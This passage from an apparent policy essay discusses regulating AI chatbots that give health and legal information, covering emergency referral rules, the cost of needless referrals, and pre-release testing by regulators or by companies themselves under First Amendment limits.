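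An emergency referral rule deals with some of those conversations, but the ChatGPT Health study suggests that a model may often fail to recognise when a referral is urgent. The rule must also limit needless referrals, since a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency but would be useless.

Making release conditional on test results is the most demanding of these measures, and the only one that depends directly on how good the answers are. The Petrie-Flom Center reports that the FDA has signalled interest in a licensing-inspired review of generative AI medical devices before release. Such a review may be expensive for small developers, and users would go without help during it. US courts are also especially suspicious of rules that require government permission to speak, so a state that required this kind of review for ordinary legal information would risk a legal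 challenge.

A company can set the same condition for itself without a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment restricts only governments. For example, it could release general legal information immediately but hold back advice on individual debt lawsuits until the model passes a test. Even a model that falls short of a lawyer could be worth releasing to people who would otherwise ignore the lawsuit.
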